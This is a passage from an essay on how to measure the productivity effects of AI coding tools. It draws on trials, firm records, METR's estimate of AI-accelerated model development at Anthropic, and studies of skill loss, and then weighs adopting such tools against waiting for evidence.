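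They went wrong when they compared the time they had spent with the time they would have spent otherwise.

If developers today overestimated their unaided time by half, as METR's did, someone who said AI made them three times as fast would be about twice as fast (3 ÷ 1.49). Varda's speedup, a few days instead of three weeks, would fall from just under 4 times to about 2.5. Someone who reported being 1.3 times as fast would be slower with AI. An error of this size matters most for modest claims, and a developer who reports a very large gain probably did get faster.

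Nobody knows whether the same correction applies now. It is based on 16 people using tools from early 2025, and the error may be smaller when the benefit is easier to see. Surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Some of the difference could therefore reflect real progress in the tools.

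The trial supports Bjarnason on one point, that experienced programmers can use a tool for many hours and still misjudge whether it saves them time. It doesn't show that his explanation, subjective validation, is correct, or that people misjudge AI tools more than they misjudge type systems. If Prechelt and Tichy had asked their volunteers how many minutes type checking saved, the answers might have been just as wrong.

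## Records of software delivered with AI

METR had trouble finding developers for its second trial who would work without AI. Researchers can instead use companies' records of ordinary work without asking anyone to give up a tool. These records show how much code people wrote, how much of it colleagues accepted and how much reached customers.

Besides commits and pull requests, these records include issues, which are entries in a team's task list, and releases, which are numbered versions of a program. A team marks an issue as resolved when the work is done. AI could greatly increase the number of commits while hardly changing the number of releases.

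### Before and after, with a comparison

A firm that produces more after buying an AI tool might have produced more anyway. Researchers therefore subtract the growth in output over the same period at firms that did not adopt the tool, a method called difference-in-differences. It is "staggered" when firms adopt at different times. The figures in this invented example are pull requests per month.

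| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in February | 250 | 330 | 396 |
| Firm B, adopts in March | 200 | 220 | 264 |
| Firm C, never adopts | 100 | 110 | 110 |

Firm A grew by 32 per cent in February, but B and C grew by 10 per cent without the tool. The estimated effect on A is therefore 1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.2, or 20 per cent. In March, B grew by 20 per cent and C not at all, so the estimate for B is also 20 per cent.

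Firm A is a bad comparison for B in March. A's staff were still getting better with the tool, so A also grew by 20 per cent, and comparing the two firms would suggest that AI had no effect on B. Newer versions of the method use only firms that have not yet adopted AI as comparisons.

The method assumes that without AI, all the firms would have grown at the same rate. If a firm bought the tool in the same month that it won a large customer, the estimated effect of AI would include the extra work done for that customer. Random assignment makes such coincidences unlikely in a trial, but here researchers have to argue that they are unlikely.

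*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers on projects without agents. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient in both groups. Without the comparison group, the change would have looked like people growing careless around AI.

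These designs are better than Ray and colleagues' comparison of languages on GitHub because they follow the same people or firms over time. Researchers could have used them to study companies that added static types, such as Dropbox.

### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied the method to 300 million work events at 718 firms, recorded between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Chen and Stratton argue that firms adopted AI at different times largely because legal checks, security approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than others. That is plausible, though a fast-growing firm might also rush these steps.

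AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects, and only the 9 per cent rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton measured output by counting resolved issues, which in their data means work running in the live product. They found no significant increase after firms adopted agents, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. The count would have understated any gain if issues had become larger, so they also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found that the average did not change.

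They trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
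|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the upper limit in the earlier version. Newer agents may be delivering more, but the set of firms also changed, so the difference between the two columns does not reliably measure progress. In both versions, output rose much less than the amount of code.

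Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much thought, and that their software breaks more often. The update changed Woodruff's mind because pull requests waited 56 per cent longer for approval and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay to monitor their engineers may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of how often the live product failed.

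### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They paired each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. They also required the earlier developer to have been active on the matching day, because people may try a new tool just as they start a burst of work.

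The effects add up over three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

| Measure | With all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Someone who counted lines of code instead could claim a seventeenfold gain for the same developers.

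Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human work. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. If code and human work have equal weight, an assumption made here to keep the sum simple, the model for one stage is:

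output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. With code and human work both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. To raise output further, the firm needs more human work at that stage, or tools that take over some of it.

Releases are not a perfect measure of output either. A team that releases a new version every month may keep that schedule but put twice as many improvements in each. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though the size of the increase varies widely among the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract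 even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

Neither measure covers software that a company builds for itself. The treasurer's booking page in the earlier example would not count as a successful app, although it might meet the club's needs.

### A company that ordered twice as much

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. Productivity meant the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the main code) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

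By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. That is a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of it came from AI, He and colleagues used a formula like this one:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + change shared by everyone that month + b × AI

As in METR's formula, b measures the effect of AI, here in the months when a developer used it. The main version by He and colleagues also includes a term for how much AI-written code the developer had accumulated. In that version, the estimated gain from AI is about 12 per cent when a developer starts using it, rising to 46 per cent at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

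The rest of the doubling happened to everyone in the same months, whether or not they used the tools. Some of it may also be due to AI, for example through software that reviews code automatically. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's pull requests by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two versions of the analysis that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools found smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant.

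The comparison group was also shrinking. Only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's second trial had the same problem, which will also make it harder for observational studies to measure what newer models add.

The 46 per cent is an average over very different cases. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older code. The weaker result in older code fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

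Studies disagree about which developers gain from AI. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains for less active developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, with data up to the end of 2024. It found that the gains went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI more.

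### What the order did to the count

After the order, the company used pull requests to measure success as well as to submit work, so a developer could help meet the target by splitting one feature into three. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Output changed little at the date of the order but rose when each developer started using AI. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

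These checks are good evidence against splitting, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. The longer pull requests may just contain wordier code. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than the total. If someone adds a fault in one pull request and repairs it in another, both count as output under the target. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

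The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise, but the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so there were more reversals. If 2 per cent of changes go wrong, for example, customers may meet 20 faults after 1,000 changes and 62 after 3,100. The total grew partly because the company had more developers, but reversals per developer also rose by 40 per cent. The count of reversals leaves out problems that nobody noticed, problems that developers patched instead of undoing the change, and code that works today but will be expensive to maintain.

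Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

This company did roughly what Woodruff had first expected, while reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms slowed down and asked for more changes. The company's target for merged pull requests may partly explain the difference, because it gives everyone a reason to approve quickly, but data from one company isn't enough to tell. The target did not include cost, and spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

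### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in a personal note that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line of code was as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

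In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR looked instead at the code's purpose, which is to make better models. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

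METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers clearly specified tasks, so it may not apply to messier work.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue this.

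METR compared Anthropic with its own past, because no similar company does this work without AI. Something other than AI could therefore have caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration is much less certain.

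Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where it had relied on the removed evidence. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

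Bjarnason wanted impartial researchers to test AI. METR is more independent than the company's own engineers and saw far more than an outside academic could. But METR's readers cannot examine the evidence themselves, so they have to trust its judgement, much as Bray trusted his talented colleagues.

### How a developer can be right about code and wrong about the firm

Demirer says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers report doing a day's work in minutes. Such reports can be accurate and still mislead an employer. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 22. With AI, the team writes 30. The developers correctly report writing 50 per cent more, but the reviewers can finish only 22 changes, so the firm delivers 10 per cent more. If changes written with AI take a tenth longer to review, the reviewers finish only 20 (22 ÷ 1.1), and the firm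 delivers no more than before.

Developers see their own work speed up, but the delay occurs while their code waits for someone else to review it. In practice, a firm would not let that queue grow forever. Chen and Stratton's November version estimates that firms cut coding labour by 23 per cent and increased review labour by 43 per cent. A developer may then code faster but spend longer reviewing other people's code, and attribute only the faster coding to AI.

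The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, the review by researchers in Leipzig that found perceived effects to be positive more often than objective ones, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five. Even the time a task takes could be measured with a stopwatch, rated on a scale or guessed as a percentage. The reviewers concluded that they could not combine the results into one average effect.

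This variety may explain some of the gap between perceived and objective results. A developer who reports writing code faster and a researcher who finds no rise in finished work can both be right, because they are describing different stages of the work. This difference in stages cannot explain METR's first trial, where developers misjudged the time they had saved on their own tasks. A manager who hears that AI has made the team 50 per cent faster therefore has to check both whether the developers write code that much faster and whether the extra code reaches the customer.

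## Whether to adopt or wait when the evidence is incomplete

Whether to adopt a tool depends on how much a company could gain or lose, as well as on how likely the tool is to work. Suppose a tool will either gain a company 20 units of value a year or lose it 10, and a manager puts the chance of a gain at 40 per cent. She believes the tool probably doesn't work, but she could reasonably adopt it because her expected gain is 2 units a year (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10). Another manager might be nearly sure that the same tool works and still keep it away from hospital records, because a failure there would do so much damage.

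### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts the ship is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself how many voyages it has survived and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

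One objection is that the owner's fault was in his actions rather than his belief, since he could have felt certain about the ship and still had it inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have had it inspected, but thinks that nobody with a strong belief can investigate it fairly. Bjarnason has a similar worry about developers who have tried AI tools and liked them.

However, Clifford says people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because they get the evidence by acting and observing the results. A team that tries a coding agent for a month to find out whether it works is following this advice. But a team behaves like the shipowner if it adopts one because a famous programmer praised it and never checks the results.

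The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that waiting is also a choice and can also go wrong. He imagines a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he can't be sure she will prove to be an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married somebody else. James calls a choice forced when it can't be avoided. According to Princeton University course notes, also titled *The Will to Believe*, any choice between doing something now and not doing it now is forced, since declining to choose amounts to not doing it.

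This does not justify believing that AI tools work. James defends believing without sufficient evidence only when the intellect cannot settle the question, and his main example is religion. On scientific questions he recommends suspending judgement, because there is seldom any hurry. Trials can show whether an agent saves time, so Clifford is the better guide to what to believe on that question. But James is right that a company may lose something while it waits to find out.

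The two also agree about experiments. James calls a choice trivial if it can be reversed. His example is a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and loses only the year if it fails. The time and money a company spends on a trial of an AI tool, and whether it can reverse the trial, therefore matter a great deal.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that, for five years, a tool will either gain a company 20 units a year or lose it 10, with a 60 per cent chance of a gain. A conclusive study will appear after one year.

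| What the company does | Total if the tool works | Total if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts it for good | +100 | −50 | 40 |
| Waits for the study, then adopts it only if it works | +80 | 0 | 48 |
| Adopts it now and drops it after a year if it fails | +100 | −10 | 56 |
| Adopts it now but never notices that it fails | +100 | −50 | 40 |

Waiting is better than adopting permanently, because the company gives up one year of gains to avoid five years of losses. Adopting now and dropping the tool if it fails is better still. But if the company can't tell from using the tool that it has failed, it keeps the tool and the average falls back to 40. A company that relies on its own experience should therefore adopt early only if that experience will show whether the tool works and the company can reverse the decision.

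Early adoption can still be better than waiting if neither condition holds perfectly. If the company has a probability q of noticing a failure after a year, early adoption averages 40 + 16q, which is higher than the 48 from waiting when q is above one half. If the company always notices a failure but stopping has a cost, each unit of that cost lowers the average by 0.4, so early adoption is better only when stopping costs less than 20 units.

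The study might also be late. If it takes two years, waiting yields an average of 36 (0.6 × 60), less than adopting permanently. If no conclusive study ever appears, waiting yields nothing. A JavaScript team that started waiting in 2012 for proof that TypeScript was worthwhile would still not have it.

A company can also adopt the tool now and read the study when it comes out. If it acted on the study, it would average 56 even if it learned nothing from its own experience. Bjarnason would doubt that it would act, because he says that people who have been fooled by a psychic or a homeopath often refuse to believe they were fooled and start to recruit others. If AI tools affect people this way, early users will ignore bad results as well as misjudge their own experience, and the average is 40 again. His advice to avoid even trying the tools depends heavily on this claim, for which there is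 little direct evidence.

A programmer starting a new project has to choose a language, so nobody could put off the choice between static and dynamic typing until the research was done. Programmers can wait for research on AI tools, though, by working as they did before. The closest precedent for adopting AI tools is therefore a team that added TypeScript or mypy to code that already worked, since that team could also have waited.

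### Going back

The third premise of the comparison argument is that AI tools resemble typing in the ways that made it reasonable to choose a type system from experience. One of these is how hard it is to reverse a bad choice, which varies widely for typing. Dropbox could have switched off mypy at any time, but Stripe could not easily leave Ruby.

Dropping an AI tool is much easier than changing languages, because a company can stop paying for the tool and keep the code it produced. But that code may be harder to work on than code the company's staff wrote themselves. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) mentions researchers' argument that AI-assisted code can increase technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in a program cause later. People may also be unwilling to go back, like the developers who withheld tasks from METR because they didn't want to do them by hand,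 so a manager who plans to drop AI if it disappoints can expect resistance.

Companies also depend on whoever supplies the technology. Bjarnason complains that TypeScript makes a business directly dependent on Microsoft and has a long history of breaking projects when they update to a new version. But TypeScript runs on the team's own computers and compiles to ordinary JavaScript, so a team that abandoned it would still have a working program. Most AI tools run on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can change the model, withdraw it or raise its price. A company can switch vendors fairly easily, because every agent takes requests in plain language and writes ordinary code, but it would still depend on the AI industry unless it ran an open model on its own machines.

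Trying an agent on a few tasks is therefore about as easy to reverse as trying an optional type checker. Reorganising a company's work around agents is more like choosing the language for its main program, which is harder to reverse.

### Loss of skill

A company could also find it hard to stop using AI if its programmers had forgotten how to work without it. Type checkers raise little concern of this kind because they leave the programmer to write the code and fix the errors, while an AI agent can do the whole task.

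*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes Anthropic's trial of 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50 per cent for those who had used AI and 67 per cent for the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.

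Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
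| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations may have learned more because of how they used AI, or they may have been more curious to begin with. These groups are also tiny. Still, the overall difference of 17 percentage points comes from a randomized comparison, and it concerns a skill developers need to check an agent's work. If they get worse at finding errors, they are less likely to notice that the tool is failing, which lowers q in the worked example.

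The assistant in the trial was much weaker than current agents, but Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents because users don't have to compose questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which students who used coding agents completed more at first but understood the code less well.

AI may also make people give up more easily. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, and those who had never had it solved 74 per cent.

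The study's design may explain part of that gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before anyone used AI, and the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had not. The AI users also skipped more problems, but in this experiment the difference was not significant. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Nobody was paid for correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist, unlike a programmer whose job depends on a repair.

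Longer studies have less consistent results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs after ChatGPT's release improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6 per cent less than average. He found no significant slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Of those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, the ones whose practice showed a greater increase in these signs tended to do better there. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practising, which his data fit but don't prove.

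Yao also describes experiments in other fields. High school pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in maths practice but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it, while pupils whose chatbot gave hints did no worse in the exam. When an AI assistant used by call-centre workers broke down, they still worked faster than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned from it.

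The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out growths called polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they carried out without AI. The study had no comparison group, so the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

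*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. But the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

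There is good evidence that people learn less when AI does a task they are trying to learn, and some evidence that asking it for hints or explanations instead avoids this. Whether experienced programmers lose skill over several years of using AI is unknown. *Conclusion* warns against treating the lack of studies as a sign that they don't. The comparison with typing is weak on this point, because programmers choosing a type system risked little loss of skill and could safely ignore the question.

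### Harm to people who did not choose the tool

Bjarnason calls the choice of TypeScript relatively harmless, but that understates the effect of types on other people. A type error in JavaScript can bill a customer 205 instead of 25, though the customer had no say in the choice of language, and type errors can occur in a hospital's software too. AI tools differ from types mainly in how much unchecked code they can add. A company that gives up static types still writes code only as fast as its programmers can, but a company that adopts agents can produce more code than its reviewers can check.

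Several studies suggest that when developers adopt AI tools, other people bear some of the burden. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records that Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers continued to produce more, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request all grew several times faster than their output. These records don't show that AI caused the increases, and the November version of Chen and Stratton's study found no significant change in bug reports per developer. *Let the Agent Do It?* also mentions developers' complaints about the effort of reviewing poor contributions written with AI. Open-source maintainers have to deal with such contributions even if they have never used an AI tool.

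Users may not notice the harm either. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) summarises research on early tools in which people using AI wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. Today's agents write much better code, so the finding about security may no longer hold, but the research is a good example of how feedback can fail when a mistake would hurt somebody other than the user.

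### The untested drug

Bjarnason's comparison of AI with an untested drug is strongest for harms of this kind. Suppose that using agents causes one extra serious security flaw in every 500 projects. A developer who finishes five projects a year has a 99 per cent chance of causing none of these flaws (0.998⁵), and will honestly report that agents are safe. Across 100,000 projects there would be 200 extra flaws, and they would harm customers who cannot inspect the code. A second danger grows with the number of users, as resistance to penicillin does. If thousands of companies use the same model, their programs may share a mistake, and an attacker who discovers it once can use it against all of them.

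Rapid adoption also makes the harm harder to measure, because researchers need people who have not used the tool. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other people to change. Developers added a feature to a Java program, some with AI and some without. New participants then each received one of these programs at random and developed it further without AI. The researchers thought their experiment might be one of the last chances to study developers with little experience of reviewing AI-written code. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring trials before a drug goes on sale.

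The best reply is that AI tools, unlike drugs, change while researchers are testing them. METR's first trial was out of date within a year. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* reports that the leading system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, solved 1.96 per cent of them in October 2023 and 78.4 per cent in April 2026. A two-year study begun in October 2023 would have reported on a tool that solved about 2 per cent of the problems, when readers could already use one that solved more than 70 per cent.

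The speed at which AI coding tools change is a strong argument against waiting for a study of how much time they save. It is a weaker argument against waiting for evidence about safety, because a drug company that changed its formula every few months would still have to test each new version. Some research also stays useful after the model has changed. People who let a tool do their practice for them will probably learn less whichever model they use, and overworked reviewers will probably continue to miss flaws.

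The comparison with typing is weaker because AI tools change faster than type systems. A 2013 experiment on Java's type checker is still largely relevant, so programmers had a better reason to wait for research on types than they now have to wait for research on AI. But their own experience with types also stayed relevant for longer. With AI tools, both research and experience go out of date, so people have to keep collecting new evidence instead of deciding once.

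### Between adopting and waiting

Companies can limit what an agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research in which developers wanted AI to have clear limits on its authority and wanted to make consequential decisions themselves. A team might let an agent edit code and run tests, but not release a new version or read customers' data. These limits remain useful when the model changes, because they don't depend on how good it is.

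A company can also start with a small part of its work. In the worked example, suppose that customers would lose 40 units in the first year if the tool failed, on top of the company's own loss of 10. Adopting the tool for everything, and dropping it after a year if it fails, would then yield 40 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50). If the company first tries the tool on a tenth of its work, the total is 82 if the tool works and −5 if it fails, for an average of 47.2. Waiting for the study yields 48, so the small trial is almost as good, and it doesn't depend on anyone publishing a study. But the trial has to be large enough to show whether the tool works.

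Informal impressions won't be enough to detect a modest benefit. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 500 tasks to detect a fall in average time from an hour to 50 minutes. One developer would need months to do that many, but ten developers each doing five a day could finish in two weeks. They could list their tasks in advance and toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each one, as Becker and colleagues did. They would also need a rule about what counts as AI. In that trial, developers working without AI could not use AI autocomplete but could use search engines, some of which use AI.

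The team also has to check that people follow the rule. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. *Conclusion* advises companies to support pre-registration, which means writing down what a study will measure, and how, before it starts. This stops an enthusiastic manager from searching the results afterwards for something that improved.

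*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends judging the results by the time from request to delivery, defect rate, security, ease of maintenance and developer satisfaction. A team could test ease of maintenance as *Echoes of AI* did, by having colleagues extend programs without telling them which were written with AI.

A trial that is too short may underestimate the tool. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days when developers at a robotics company tried agents. Many had little experience with agents, and their solutions were worse than those written without AI. By the second day the gap had narrowed in code quality and readability but had mostly remained in how well the programs worked. A team that stopped after the first day would have missed the improvement, and one that tested only its most enthusiastic users might expect too much from everyone else. Repeating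 the trial every few months would help with both problems and show whether newer models had changed the result.

Even a good team trial will not detect a flaw that occurs once in 500 projects. Where such a flaw would harm other people, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before relying on the tool. *Inductive Risk* sets out an argument by the philosophers Rudner and Douglas that the amount of evidence people require should depend on the cost of being wrong. The worked example shows how much difference this can make. If p is the chance that the tool works, a year's use pays on average when:

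p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

If adopting a tool gains 20 units when it works and loses 10 when it fails, the expected gain is positive only when p, the probability that it works, is above one third. If customers would also lose 170 units in a failure, the total loss is 180, and p has to be above 90 per cent.

The treasurer building a booking page for a sports club can therefore start with a few good reports and a trial version that holds no personal data. A company writing a login library needs much more evidence, because thousands of people may depend on it without knowing it exists. Varda's experience with OAuth shows that one confident expert is not a sufficient check. The company could ask a second specialist to review the code, pay people to attack it, and release it to a few customers first. It should take the same steps for a library written by hand, because a stolen account harms a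 customer just as much when a person made the mistake.
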